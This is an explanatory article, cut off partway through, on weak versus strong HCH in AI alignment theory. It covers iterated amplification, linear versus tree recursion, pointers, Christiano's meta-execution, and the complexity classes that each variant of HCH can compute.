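# Weak and strong HCH, and the role of linear and tree recursion in amplification

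## What is HCH, and how is it related to training an AI?

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an imaginary process in which a person answers a question with the help of perfect copies of herself, each of whom can consult further copies in the same way. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people want. Researchers use HCH to picture what one family of training methods would produce if the training worked perfectly. It has two main versions, weak and strong. In weak HCH, each copy receives one short question, returns one short answer and then disappears. Strong HCH also allows continued dialogue with a copy and the use of pointers, short names that a copy can pass on without reading what they stand for.

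In *Humans Consulting HCH*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2016) defined HCH by imagining a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So when Hugh consults it, he is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on.

The definition fits on one line. Write H(q, M) for the answer Hugh gives to question q when he has machine M on his desk. Then HCH is a machine M* for which

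M*(q) = H(q, M*) for every question q.

Christiano wanted a precise stand-in for "a human's enlightened judgment", which is roughly what a person would conclude if she had far more time to think. Anyone who wants an AI to act as Hugh would approve on reflection has to define reflection, and HCH is one exact definition. Christiano thought it had plenty of problems but knew of nothing better. Rafael Harth noted in a comment on the post that the definition doesn't specify how long each copy may think. He reads HCH as a family of processes, one for each choice of human and time limit, and the time a person spends waiting for the copies below her must not count toward her limit.

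For example, suppose Hugh wants to know whether to have laser eye surgery or keep his glasses, and each copy of him has an hour and an internet connection. Hugh first asks which factors the ten most relevant Reddit posts on the decision discuss, and a copy reads them and answers "appearance, cost, and risk of complications". He asks another copy which factors the latest clinical trial mentions. Then he asks a third copy what he should decide, given how the options compare on these factors. The subquestions come from a talk by Andreas Stuhlmüller, the founder of the research organisation Ought, who had a slightly different aim. He wanted a way to judge which of two experts' answers is better.

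That last question is too big to answer in an hour, so the third copy asks three more: how surgery and glasses compare on appearance, on cost over ten years, and on complications. It weighs the replies and reports that the risks outweigh the benefits, and Hugh reads this and answers. Seven people, including Hugh, have worked on the question, and none of them needed to see all of it. The copies share Hugh's memories and ways of thinking, but they know nothing about the work in progress except what their question contains. If Hugh's preferences on this occasion matter to the comparison, he has to write them into the question.

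### How the recursion ends

Richard Kennaway, another commenter, asked how such a process could ever finish. If the real Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, a perfect copy of him must do the same. A reader posting as Vaniver conceded that some strategies do fail this way. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, the chain of copies never ends and none of them works on the question. A better strategy is to answer whatever he can alone and split up the rest. Vaniver's example was a mathematical conjecture that Hugh cannot prove, but could if he had lemmas A, B and C, so he asks for those. The copy working on A asks for three smaller lemmas, and the copy working on the first of these sees a proof and sends it back up. The copies are the same person, but they behave differently because they have different questions. One drawback is that copies in separate branches may prove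 the same lemma thousands of times.

Kennaway then stated the condition that makes this work. Hugh must only ask questions that are "smaller" than his own, and it must be impossible for questions to keep getting smaller forever. Suppose every question has a size, which is a whole number from 0 up. Hugh answers questions of size 0 without the machine, and for any larger question he asks the machine only questions of smaller size. The answers to questions of size 0 are then fixed. They determine the answers to questions of size 1, which determine those of size 2, and so on, so every question has exactly one answer. If a topic has no natural measure of size, Hugh can attach a counter to each question, lower it by one at every call, and have the copy that receives zero answer as best it can. Vaniver suggested something similar, in which copies pass along a number for how finely the question has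 already been divided.

Kennaway still doubted that the copies would do more than reach an unaided Hugh's answer faster. But if each copy has just an hour, together they may do thousands of years of work, which no single Hugh could do. Whether hours split among many people can achieve as much as the same hours spent by one person is a separate and much harder question.

Without Kennaway's condition the definition stops picking out a single process. Imagine that Hugh, faced with some yes-or-no question, asks the machine that very question and repeats what it returns. The equation above then requires only that the machine's answer equal itself. "Yes" satisfies it and so does "no". If Hugh instead returned the opposite of what he read, no fixed answer would satisfy the equation at all. (A machine allowed to answer at random could satisfy it by saying "yes" exactly half the time.)

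Mathematicians call a solution of such an equation a fixed point, and the commenter cousin_it worried that some fixed points might be bad. One might be a "universal answer", a text that brainwashes any Hugh who reads it into returning the same text. This would be a consistent solution, since every copy would return the text after reading it in the answer from the copy below. Christiano agreed that when questions lead back to themselves, HCH is not uniquely defined, even for a fully specified human. He said that if a bad solution exists, somebody has to work to rule it out, and he would not count on a method finding the good one by luck. Where Kennaway's condition holds, a universal answer is hard to start, because the copies at the bottom read nobody's answers and one of them would have to write the text unprompted.

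### From HCH to a trained model

Nobody can run HCH, since there are no perfect copies of Hugh. What a developer can do is train a model to imitate Hugh, give Hugh that model as his assistant, and train a new model to imitate the pair. This is iterated amplification. Call the starting model A(0), trained to answer as Hugh does alone. Each round then has two steps:

1. **Amplification.** Hugh answers questions with access to A(k). He may consult it several times per question, so the two together should manage more than A(k) does by itself.
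2. **Distillation.** The developer trains a new model, A(k+1), to give directly the answers that Hugh gave with A(k)'s help.

Later arguments mostly rely on the version that Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Hubinger writes Amp(M) for the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to model M, and defines *imitative amplification* as repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M). The model can take the human's part on some fixed share of the questions, so the human doesn't have to be present every time. If training produced a model that exactly matched its own amplified version, then M = Amp(M), which is Christiano's equation. HCH is therefore the ideal limit of the method, though Hubinger points out that reaching it would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and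 infinite training time.

With perfect distillation, the models approach that limit one question size at a time: A(0) agrees with HCH on questions of size 0, A(1) on questions up to size 1, and A(k) on questions up to size k. It is less clear how much depth a real training round adds. More rounds don't help with questions that lead back to themselves. If Hugh repeats whatever the model tells him, every later model inherits A(0)'s answer, right or wrong. If he contradicts the model, the answer flips every round. In these toy cases, the result either depends on the starting model or never settles, which partly answers cousin_it, who had also asked whether an approximation to HCH would find the right fixed point.

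OpenAI describes amplification as a way to build a training signal from scratch for tasks that lack one. Its first experiments replaced the human with an algorithm, because using real people would have complicated a prototype.

Christiano had already distinguished the ideal from what a learning algorithm could achieve. For a prediction algorithm P, he defined HCHᴾ as P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. P's prediction of HCH itself would generally be more accurate, but it is harder to implement because nobody has ever recorded an answer from HCH, whereas a developer can record what Hugh says after using an existing model. HCHᴾ cannot be more capable than P, and Christiano guessed that it would probably be less capable. He was more hopeful about a variant in which a reinforcement learning algorithm, one that learns by seeking reward, maximises the evaluation given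 by a human who has the system's help. He also noted that, with any algorithm, a human who is more guarded about what she accepts from her assistant gets a system that better reflects her interests but can do less.

### Chains, trees and loops

Hugh's laser surgery question split into three. He might have asked only one subquestion, and each copy below him only one more. Programmers have names for these patterns, and two textbook functions show the difference. The factorial of n is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, with the factorial of 0 set at 1:

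```
def factorial(n):
    if n == 0:
        return 1
    return n * factorial(n - 1)
```

This is **linear recursion**, in which each call makes at most one further call, so the calls form a chain. Computing factorial(5) takes six calls, for 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. In HCH, Hugh receives "What is the factorial of 5?", asks a copy for the factorial of 4, and multiplies the reply by 5.

In the Fibonacci sequence, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, each number is the sum of the two before it:

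```
def fib(n):
    if n < 2:
        return n
    return fib(n - 1) + fib(n - 2)
```

Here a call can make two further calls, which makes it **tree recursion**. Computing fib(5) takes 15 calls and fib(30) takes 2,692,537, most of which repeat work done in another branch. The tree for fib(30) is still shallow, with no path longer than 30 calls. In general, if every copy asks b subquestions (the branching factor) and the tree has d levels below the top (its depth), the lowest level alone holds b^d copies. If b = 1, the lowest level holds one copy at any depth.

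**Iteration** needs no calls at all. A loop updates a running value:

```
def factorial_loop(n):
    result = 1
    for i in range(1, n + 1):
        result = result * i
    return result
```

In the recursive factorial, five multiplications wait until the bottom call returns, while in the loop none do. The same problem can therefore be solved with different patterns. Fibonacci numbers, for example, can also be computed with a loop that remembers the last two values, or with a chain in which each call returns two numbers instead of one. So a problem may not need a tree even if somebody naturally solves it with one.

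The word "iterated" in iterated amplification refers to the repeated training rounds, not to how many questions Hugh asks within a round. He may ask A(k) one question, in which case the models learn to imitate a chain, or ten, in which case they learn to imitate a tree.

### Measuring what a process can compute

Comparing chains with trees, or weak HCH with strong, requires a way to measure how hard problems are. Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no problems into classes by how the time or memory a program needs grows with the input length n, and four of these classes are relevant here.

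- **P** contains the problems that some program solves in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial, such as n² or n³. An example is whether a route exists between two points on a map.
- **PSPACE** limits memory to a polynomial and leaves time free. An example is whether the player to move can win from a given position of the board game Hex, on a board of any size. A program can try every line of play, which may take exponentially long, but it only has to remember one line at a time.
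- **EXP**, also written EXPTIME, allows a number of steps such as 2ⁿ, or 2 raised to any polynomial in n. The winning question for chess on an n-by-n board belongs here, provided no rule cuts long games short.
- **R** contains every problem that some program always settles eventually, with no limit on time or memory. One example is the truth of statements about whole numbers that use addition but no multiplication. Whether an arbitrary program ever stops lies outside R.

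Each class contains the one before it. A program that runs for t steps can only fill about t cells of memory, so P lies inside PSPACE. A program with polynomial memory can pass through at most exponentially many states before it repeats one, so PSPACE lies inside EXP. It is harder to show that a larger class contains problems that the smaller one doesn't.

The proof that EXP contains problems outside P goes back to Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns in the 1960s. *A negative answer to the final question in "Les petits cailloux"* (2026) extends the same argument to a more general kind of machine. The input is the text of a program, padded with filler to length n, and the problem is to decide whether that program fails to output "yes" on this same input within 2ⁿ steps. Running the program and counting its steps solves the problem in exponential time. If some program D solved it in polynomial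 time, we could give D its own text, with enough padding that D finishes in under 2ⁿ steps. D would then output "yes" exactly if it did not output "yes", which is impossible. So the problem is in EXP and not in P. Replacing 2ⁿ with 2 to the power 2ⁿ gives a problem in R that is not in EXP.

No one has proved that P and PSPACE differ, though most researchers believe they do. For decades, the best lower bounds on general machines for problems solvable in linear memory were only around n log n steps. Ryan Williams improved on this in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (2025) by showing that any computation of t steps can be redone in memory of about √(t log t). It follows that some problems solvable in linear memory need close to n² steps. Separating P from PSPACE would take a PSPACE problem that needs more than nᵏ steps for every k, and Williams' result would imply that one exists if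 the memory could be reduced to t^ε for every ε above zero. *A Bisimulation-Invariance-Based Approach to the Separation of Polynomial Complexity Classes* (2026) uses a different approach, based on sets of trees, but leaves the last step unproved.

Nobody appears to have separated P from PSPACE, or PSPACE from EXP, in 2026. In November AI systems proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that P differs from NP (the class of problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check). In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called this the year's most important result in the field so far, though he added that it supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes. Separating P from PSPACE, or PSPACE from EXP, would almost certainly have ranked higher. Nor has anyone shown that P equals PSPACE. NP lies between them, so equality would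 imply P = NP, which Fortnow still listed as an open question on 3 December in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

Whether PSPACE equals EXP is also an open question. P and EXP are known to differ, so PSPACE must differ from at least one of them. A proof that PSPACE equals EXP would therefore show that P differs from PSPACE. *Unconditional Time and Space Complexity Lower Bounds for Intersection Non-Emptiness* (2025) derives that equality, but only from an unproved hypothesis.

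It is fair to ask how far to trust the common belief in the unproved separations after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 2026. The hypothesis was a standard assumption about how slowly any program must solve certain NP problems. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that the refutation lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and that VP ≠ VNP brought it back to 96%. Confidence in P ≠ PSPACE should be at least as high, since it follows from P ≠ NP. If one form of HCH reaches PSPACE and another reaches only P, they differ in power only if P ≠ PSPACE. The same claim about EXP and P needs no unproved assumption.

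## What separates weak HCH from strong HCH, and is it branching?

Strong HCH adds continued dialogue and pointers to weak HCH. Neither addition is branching, which depends on how many copies Hugh consults, and both versions let him consult more than one.

The names cause some of the confusion. According to *Epistemology of HCH*, Christiano's original definition describes what people now call weak HCH. The adjective became necessary after he extended the definition in a later post, "Strong HCH", and plain "HCH" has since been used for both. In *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), Alex Zhu warns that most people take "HCH" to mean the weak version, while Christiano had switched to meaning the strong one. Christiano endorsed this guide to his work, apart from small points he might have put differently.

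### Going back to the same copy

In the laser surgery example, one copy reads the latest clinical trial and reports which factors it mentions. Suppose dry eyes are among them, and Hugh, who already has dry eyes, wants to know whether the trial admitted people like him. In weak HCH, the copy that read the trial no longer exists. Hugh can ask a new copy, but it has to find and read the trial itself, and it knows about the earlier exchange only if Hugh includes it in the question. In strong HCH, he can ask the copy that has just read the trial.

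Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* calls this "internal dialog" and has a notation for it. Hugh creates an assistant and gets a pointer, @1, to a copy that nobody has spoken to yet. When he sends @1 a question, he receives an answer and a new pointer, @2, to the same copy as it is after the exchange. A question to @2 continues the conversation and yields @3. But @1 and @2 remain available, so Hugh can return to @2 and ask a different question. The copy that answers him then remembers the first exchange but not the question that produced @3.

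A real person's mental state can't be saved and resumed later. Ought wanted systems that could run on human workers with 15 minutes each, so it saved a workspace for every task, containing the question, the subquestions with their answers, and any notes. When there is a follow-up, a different worker reopens the workspace and continues from there. Anything the first worker thought but didn't write down is lost. Ought accepts this, provided the workspace contains enough information for the new worker.

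Ought handles waiting in the same way. If a worker's clock is paused while she waits for answers to her subquestions, she gets extra time to think, which breaks the rule that nobody works for long. If she has to write a small program in advance to combine the answers, she can do much less with them. Ought therefore prefers to stop her clock and let somebody else continue from her notes.

Part of this is possible in weak HCH too. Hugh can paste a whole conversation into a new question and ask a fresh copy to continue it, and for a short exchange that should work about as well as talking to the original. It fails once the conversation outgrows a short question, or once the original copy has spent so long on its material that a fresh one can't catch up within its own time limit. If copies have an hour per message, a copy that has answered ten messages has had ten hours to learn about eye surgery.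 No copy in weak HCH ever gets ten hours. (A copy that experienced may leave the human above it with little to do, which is one objection to dialogue.)

### Messages that nobody reads in full

In Ought's notation for pointers, square brackets mark the part of a message that arrives as a label. If Hugh asks "What is 300 × [5019]?", the copy sees something like "What is 300 × #1?" It can open #1 to read the number, or include #1 unopened in its own question.

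This saves nothing with a four-digit number, but #1 could also be a book. Ought's example stores the book as a linked list, where each message holds a few sentences and a pointer to the rest. A copy reads the opening and decides whether to follow the pointer or leave that to another copy. Replies can also contain pointers, so a copy can return an answer far longer than it could write in an hour, as long as other copies wrote the parts.

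A pointer can also refer to a copy, including everything that copy remembers. Christiano illustrates this with a request for the smallest element of a list "according to [blue]", where [blue] is an assistant who can say which of two items is larger. The copy searching the list can ask [blue], so it doesn't need its own idea of "larger". Hugh could do the same for his eyes. In weak HCH he has to write his preferences into every question that depends on them, whereas in strong HCH he can explain them to one copy, at any length, and attach a pointer to that copy wherever they matter.

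Follow-ups can do much of what pointers do, and vice versa. Suppose messages may point to copies but not to text. Hugh asks one copy to remember the number 7 and a pointer to a second copy, who remembers 2 and a pointer to a third, and so on. The copies now form a list, which anyone can read by asking each copy for its number and its pointer.

Now suppose the reverse, that messages can include pointers to text but each copy answers only once. To continue an old conversation, Hugh attaches a pointer to the transcript and asks a fresh copy to take over. If the transcript is too long, the fresh copy can ask other copies about the parts it doesn't have time to read. This may lose whatever the original copy understood but never put into words, which Ought also gives up when it changes workers.

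### Sorting a million numbers

Suppose somebody wants Hugh to sort a million numbers, but no copy can read more than a few hundred in its hour. Ought uses a million-element list to show where plain recursion breaks down. In weak HCH the question has to contain the whole list, so it is too long to give to the first copy. Dividing the work doesn't help, because the copy who would divide the list would first have to receive it.

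An outsider could cut the list into 10,000 pieces of 100 numbers and give each piece to a different copy to sort. But somebody then has to combine the sorted pieces into a list of a million numbers, which is too long for any copy to write.

Weak HCH seems to do better if every copy can read the list on a website and the question has a short answer, such as "What is the 500,000th smallest number?" Hugh guesses a value and asks how many numbers lie below it. If each copy splits its share of the list equally among ten others, then four levels down, 10,000 copies each count 100 numbers, and the copies above them add up the counts. Hugh then uses the total to raise or lower his guess. If the numbers are whole and below a million, he needs at most 20 guesses.

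It is debatable whether this still counts as weak HCH. "Numbers 501 to 600 on that page" works like a pointer, except that the website supplies it and the copies can't make new ones. So the line between weak and strong HCH depends partly on what the copies can access. An internet connection gives them some of the benefit of pointers to existing data, but it doesn't let them build and return a sorted list of a million numbers.

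With pointers, they can. Let the original list be a message that reads "[left half] followed by [right half]", where each half has the same form, down to single numbers. A sorted list has the form "first number, then [rest]". Hugh's copies can then follow a standard method called merge sort:

```
def sort(items):
    if holds_one_number(items):
        return items
    left, right = halves(items)
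    return merge(sort(left), sort(right))

def merge(a, b):
    if is_empty(a):
        return b
    if is_empty(b):
        return a
    if first(a) <= first(b):
        return join(first(a), merge(rest(a), b))
    return join(first(b), merge(a, rest(b)))
```

A separate copy handles each call to either function. A copy whose task is "Sort #1" opens #1 and finds two pointers. It asks one copy to sort the left half and another to sort the right half, and receives a pointer to each sorted half. It then asks a third copy to merge them and returns the result. If the list holds more than one number, the copy sorts it without seeing any of the numbers.

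Each merging copy does look at numbers, but only two. If one sorted list begins with 2 and the other with 4, the copy asks another copy to merge the rest of the first list with the whole of the second, receives a pointer to the result, and replies "2, then [result]".

The method uses both patterns of recursion. Sorting is a tree, since each copy hands out two halves, and merging is a chain, since each merging copy calls at most one more. If every split is as even as possible, the halving takes only 20 steps, whereas the last merge can be a chain of a million copies. The whole job takes at most about 22 million copies. None of them needs a follow-up question, so pointers alone are enough for this task. (They are enough for a great deal more, since Ought argues that recursion with pointers can carry out any computation.)

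Most of those copies would do exactly the same thing. Each of the 999,999 copies that split a list sees the task "Sort #1", opens #1, and finds "#2 followed by #3", whatever numbers lie underneath. Ought suggests storing each human decision and reusing it when the same situation returns. Pointers make this much more effective because two situations count as the same if they differ only in the contents of unopened pointers, so a real person would need to make the splitting decision only once.

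### Meta-execution

Christiano wrote code for a process he called meta-execution, which contains strong HCH and has rules more exact than any short definition. He wanted to combine many copies of an agent A into a more capable and more robust agent with the same values. Everything in the process is either an agent or a message, and a message is text with pointers to other messages or to agents.

The process starts in an unexpected way, since the first copy doesn't receive the user's question. It receives a message such as "What should an agent in state [red] do after receiving input [blue]?" Here [blue] is the question, and [red] is whatever the agent remembers from before. At first the copy can read only that sentence. It can then do four things:

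1. View a message by following a pointer to it.
2. Spawn a new agent and receive a pointer to it.
3. Ask an agent something and read the reply. The message can contain further messages in parentheses, with pointers inside them.
4. Reply, which ends the copy's own work and sends the answer to whoever asked.

For the million numbers, the copy might view [blue] and find "Sort [purple]". It spawns an agent, asks it to sort [purple], and learns that the sorted version is [black]. Then it replies that the agent should output [black].

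A computer turns this reply into an action by asking more questions. It asks what string the agent should output, what the string's first character is, what remains after that character, and what the character's numerical code is. If necessary, it goes down to yes-or-no questions, and it asks again if the reply is neither yes nor no. It also asks what state the agent should end up in and stores that reply unchanged. The stored message becomes [red] in the next round.

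Every agent also has a budget of operations, which is 10⁹ for the first copy in Christiano's example. Viewing or sending a message uses one operation, and the sender must also give the recipient a share of its remaining budget. The recipient returns whatever it doesn't use. An agent that runs out must reply at once, but it can reply with an error message that explains the problem and requests more operations.

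Every question uses up some of the budget, so each copy has fewer operations available than the one that asked it. The recursion therefore has to end, with the budget serving as the counter in Kennaway's condition. The same budget allows a chain to go much deeper than a tree. A copy in a chain can pass on everything it has left, so 10⁹ operations could allow nearly a billion levels. If each copy splits its budget evenly between two others, the tree has fewer than 30 levels, because halving a billion 30 times leaves less than one.

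No message or agent ever changes. Sorting the list creates a new version, and [purple] still points to the unsorted one. When A answers a question, the computer keeps A as it was and adds A′, who remembers the exchange, just as @1 remains alongside @2 in Ought's notation. Functional programming languages such as Lisp use the same style.

Christiano's reason for it concerns alignment. As long as a copy can affect the rest of the process only through its reply, its job is simply to send back whatever is most helpful to the copy that asked. Once copies can overwrite things that others rely on, a helpful copy also has to know who uses what and what they expect to find there. An ordinary program depends on a set of agreements about such things, and in meta-execution the agent would need them built in from the start. Christiano thought no other model of computation offered a comparably simple rule.

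He summed meta-execution up as strong HCH, plus messages with pointers, plus "a level of indirection". The indirection is the odd opening question, whose purpose isn't obvious. In *What does "meta-execution without indirection" look like?*, Liam Donovan guessed that without it the first copy would just receive the user's question. On his reading, the recursion and pointers make the system more capable, and the indirection makes it more secure.

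In Ought's version of strong HCH, even the words of the question are behind pointers, first word by word and then letter by letter, so no copy has to read the whole text. If reading it all at once would make a copy malfunction, other copies may be able to analyse it piece by piece. Strong HCH doesn't require this, and works the same way if the first copy reads the question directly.

### Three definitions of strong HCH

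Descriptions of strong HCH differ. Christiano and Ought include both follow-up questions and pointers, and their pointers can refer to agents as well as text. Hubinger's arguments about complexity use a simpler version that adds only pointers to text. The difference has little effect on what HCH can compute, because a copy can continue a conversation from a pointer to its transcript. Hubinger's version is easier to reason about because each copy still answers once and keeps no memory.

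*Paul's research agenda FAQ* differs more. Zhu describes the agents in strong HCH as communicating directly and sharing an external memory that they read from and write to. He also puts a trained assistant in each box instead of a human. He expects weak HCH to struggle with his example of a person who doesn't know calculus and has to build a rocket. He suggests that in strong HCH, the knowledge could build up in the shared memory while the humans do small jobs on it, like ants in a colony, but he is unsure how this would work in detail.

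A memory that every copy can write to conflicts with the rule that nothing changes. Suppose two copies in distant branches are both working on [purple], one sorting it and the other looking for the position of the number 12. If the sorting copy writes its result over the original, the searching copy may report a position in a list that no longer exists. Both copies did what they were asked, but one affected the other without going through the copies who had asked the questions, which Christiano's rule prevents.

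Immutable messages can still support a growing body of knowledge. A copy that learns something about rockets returns a new message containing its finding and a pointer to everything known before. The next copy receives a pointer to that message, while a copy that holds the older pointer still sees what it saw before. Copies share information only through questions and answers, so somebody has to pass the latest version on.

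Christiano's endorsement of the FAQ suggests that he read "shared memory" as loose wording for something like this, though he may not have thought about the phrase. Where the definitions conflict, his own rules are the better guide to what strong HCH means.

Ought's list of mechanisms also supports keeping writable memory separate, since edits are a different entry from internal dialog and pointers. With edits, a worker can overwrite part of a workspace, for instance by putting a new result into a slot labelled A. Ought then considers workspaces that stay open after producing an answer. If someone later improves the answer, the workspace that relied on the old one is marked "stale", and a worker has to look at it again. That would deal with the problem of the two lists, but it needs mechanisms that strong HCH doesn't have.

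Some things outside the process do change, such as a user in the middle of a conversation. For these cases, Ought proposes a pointer that nobody can copy. An agent that passes the pointer on loses it, and sending a message uses it up and returns a new one, so two copies of an agent can never hold conflicting conversations with the user at the same time.

### The claim that weak HCH is a chain

None of these definitions specifies how many copies Hugh may ask, but the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah once took branching to be the difference between weak and strong HCH. When a user called riceissa asked on the forum LessWrong how the various recursive approaches to alignment relate to each other, Shah answered with a list of definitions. In his first version, weak HCH used linear recursion and strong HCH used tree recursion.

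This puzzled riceissa, because the comments under Christiano's original post mention a "branching factor", and in one of them Hugh asks for lemmas A, B and C. Shah at first replied that the commenters must have meant strong HCH. Riceissa could see how a chain would compute a factorial, but asked how it would handle a question like whether to get laser eye surgery. Riceissa also pointed out that Zhu pictures weak HCH as an infinite tree of humans in boxes. Shah then reread Zhu's FAQ and Christiano's post on strong HCH, concluded that both versions use tree recursion, and removed the claim from his answer.

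He was right to withdraw it, as the comments on the original post show. There, cousin_it asked what HCH could do if each human had one day and ten queries, with ten levels in total. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough for people who start without calculus to arrive at general relativity, if they could also use pointers. The model already gave each person ten queries, and pointers were the addition that would strengthen it.

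The definition leads to the same conclusion. In M*(q) = H(q, M*), Hugh receives the whole machine M*, which can answer any question, and the equation doesn't limit him to using it once. Zhu also argues that weak HCH could do the mental work of an economy as large as that of the United States, because one Hugh can set up a team whose members can set up teams of their own. This requires branching, since each Hugh in a chain consults only one other.

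The mistake is easy to make because Christiano's post describes Hugh as consulting "a copy of Hugh, who is able to consult a copy of Hugh", which sounds like a queue of people. But the phrase only follows a single path through the process. It doesn't imply that each Hugh can consult only one copy, just as saying that everyone has a parent, who has a parent, doesn't imply that anyone has only one.

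Weak HCH is usually summarized as one short question per copy, which can also make it seem linear. But this summary limits only how many questions a copy receives, so each copy could still ask several. Zhu's FAQ adds to the impression because one of its remarks on weak HCH describes a chain, in which a human makes partial progress and gives it to another copy to continue.

Hugh can choose to work in a chain, and a developer can force him to. Shah made this point in an exchange with Donovan, in *All of Liam Donovan's Comments + Replies*. He wrote that an amplification procedure approximates a linear HCH instead of a tree if it allows only a single question to a single assistant. If it uses no assistants and just supplies the agent with more and more facts, the result doesn't look like HCH at all. Linear HCH is therefore a restricted form of HCH, and the restriction makes sense for both weak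 and strong HCH.

To decide whether strong HCH is linear, we should count messages rather than the copies consulted. If Hugh puts ten questions to one assistant, he has consulted one copy but sent ten messages. Since @2 stays available after Hugh has spoken to it, two different questions to @2 also lead to two separate conversations, which is effectively a branch. A process is linear if each copy sends at most one message that calls for an answer, and it is a tree if a copy can send two or more. With the one-message limit, strong HCH keeps its pointers but has no real dialogue.

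All four combinations are then possible. Ought calls the linear, weak case "iteration" and writes it, for three calls, as

f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init"))).

The innermost worker goes first and receives the task x, the number of calls still to come (2), and a placeholder instead of notes. She writes notes for the next worker, who improves them, and the last worker gives the answer. Ought considers this much more powerful than a single 15-minute session because the workers can plan, sketch and revise. The notes must stay short enough to read and write in the time available. Hugh can produce the same chain in HCH by asking one copy for its best notes so far and then improving them, even though the chain looks like a loop from outside.

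For the tree, weak case, Ought uses the multiplication 351 × 5019. Hugh can ask one copy for 300 × 5019, another for 50 × 5019, and add 5019 himself:

1,505,700 + 250,950 + 5,019 = 1,761,669.

Every question and answer fits on one line, so nobody needs a pointer.

In the linear, strong case, a chain of copies could add up the million numbers. Each copy receives the running total and a pointer to the remaining numbers. It opens the pointer, adds the first number to the total, and asks one other copy to continue with the rest. Merge sort is an example of the tree, strong case.

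| | Weak HCH: short messages, each copy answers once | Strong HCH: messages can contain pointers |
|---|---|---|
| **Linear:** each copy asks at most one question | Improving a draft, with short notes passing from one copy to the next | Adding up a million numbers, with a running total and a pointer to the rest |
| **Tree:** a copy can ask two or more questions | Multiplying 351 by 5019 by splitting it into smaller products | Sorting a million numbers by sorting each half and merging the results |

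## What does branching add to what weak HCH can compute?

Branching moves weak HCH up one step in the sequence P, PSPACE, EXP. With polynomial recursion depth, a chain of copies can solve the problems in P, and a tree can solve those in PSPACE. With exponential depth, a chain can solve the problems in PSPACE, and a tree can solve those in EXP.

| | Chain | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| **Polynomial depth** | P | PSPACE |
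| **Exponential depth** | PSPACE | EXP |

Each entry is exact, so this form of weak HCH can solve every problem in the class and none outside it. In July 2020 Hubinger published a proof that weak HCH can solve everything in PSPACE and, six days later, one for EXP. He didn't distinguish chains from trees, but his PSPACE proof needs only a chain, while his EXP proof uses a tree. The arguments for polynomial depth, and the arguments that no entry can be larger, are new here, though they only apply textbook methods to HCH.

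### A human who works in polynomial time

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Hubinger, 2020) models the human as a program that runs in polynomial time. This can be any such program, and a different one for each problem. Asking the model a question counts as one step, however much computation the model needs to answer it. Hubinger sets no limit on the model's computing power because he is asking what the model would get right if training were perfect.

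A comparison of chains with trees needs slightly more exact assumptions. Let n be the length of the question at the top, and choose a polynomial p(n), such as n³. Then assume the following:

1. Hugh is deterministic, so two copies with the same question do exactly the same thing.
2. No copy works for more than p(n) steps, not counting the time it spends waiting.
3. No question or answer is longer than p(n) characters.
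4. The recursion always ends, as under Kennaway's condition.

Depth is polynomial if it stays below some polynomial in n, and exponential if it stays below 2 raised to such a polynomial. Exponential depth is possible with short messages. For example, if every question includes a 100-bit counter that goes down by one with each call, the counter can start above 10³⁰, which allows a chain of that many calls.

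The depth can't be more than exponential either. If a question appeared twice on the same path, the second copy to receive it would do what the first did, so the question would appear again and the path would never end. All the questions on a path are therefore different, and there are only exponentially many texts of at most p(n) characters. So the bottom row of the table describes weak HCH with no limit on depth.

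The upper limits in the table apply only under the fourth assumption, which rules out questions that lead back to themselves. If such questions were allowed, Hugh could contradict the machine whenever its answers broke some rule, as he did in the example where he returned the opposite of what he read. Only answers that obeyed the rule would then satisfy the equation for HCH, and finding them might take more than exponential time.

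Commenters on Hubinger's post doubted that P describes a person well. One said he could solve any logic puzzle of a certain kind with fewer than ten clauses, although the general problem is among the hardest in NP, but couldn't multiply a trillion numbers, which is in P. A complexity class describes how the work grows as questions get longer, but Hugh has only an hour. Another commenter added that a problem can be in P without anybody knowing a program that solves it. Hubinger replied that his proofs can reasonably be read as analogies that help show how powerful each proposal is in theory. The table can be read the same way.

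### Why every copy needs the same limit

If each copy could instead work for a time polynomial in the length of its own question, messages could grow at every level. For example, if each copy asks a question twice as long as the one it received, a 100-character question grows to over 100 million characters after 20 levels.

If messages can grow, a single chain could run any program that eventually stops. This is easiest to see with a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer used in complexity theory proofs. It has a tape of cells that each hold one symbol, a head positioned over one cell, and an internal state. In each step, the machine reads the symbol under the head, writes a new one, changes its state and moves the head by at most one cell. The machine's configuration consists of the tape's contents, the head's position and the internal state.

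Hugh receives a configuration and works out the next one. If the machine has stopped, he reports its verdict. Otherwise he asks a copy to continue from the new configuration, and he passes the reply back up. As a program, the whole strategy is:

```
def run(configuration):
    if has_stopped(configuration):
        return verdict(configuration)
    return run(next_step(configuration))
```

The configuration grows by at most one cell per step, so each copy does little more than copy out its own question. The chain ends when the machine stops, however many steps that takes, so it can solve every problem in R. Without a common limit, neither strong HCH's pointers nor branching would change which problems HCH can solve, because an ordinary program can carry out any recursion that always ends. Hubinger avoids this by including the original problem in every question and measuring all lengths against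 it.

### Polynomial depth

A chain of polynomial depth solves exactly the problems in P. The top copy can solve any of these by itself, and the chain can't solve anything else because an ordinary computer can do the work of all the copies, one after another, in polynomial time. For example, n² copies that each work for n³ steps take n⁵ steps in total.

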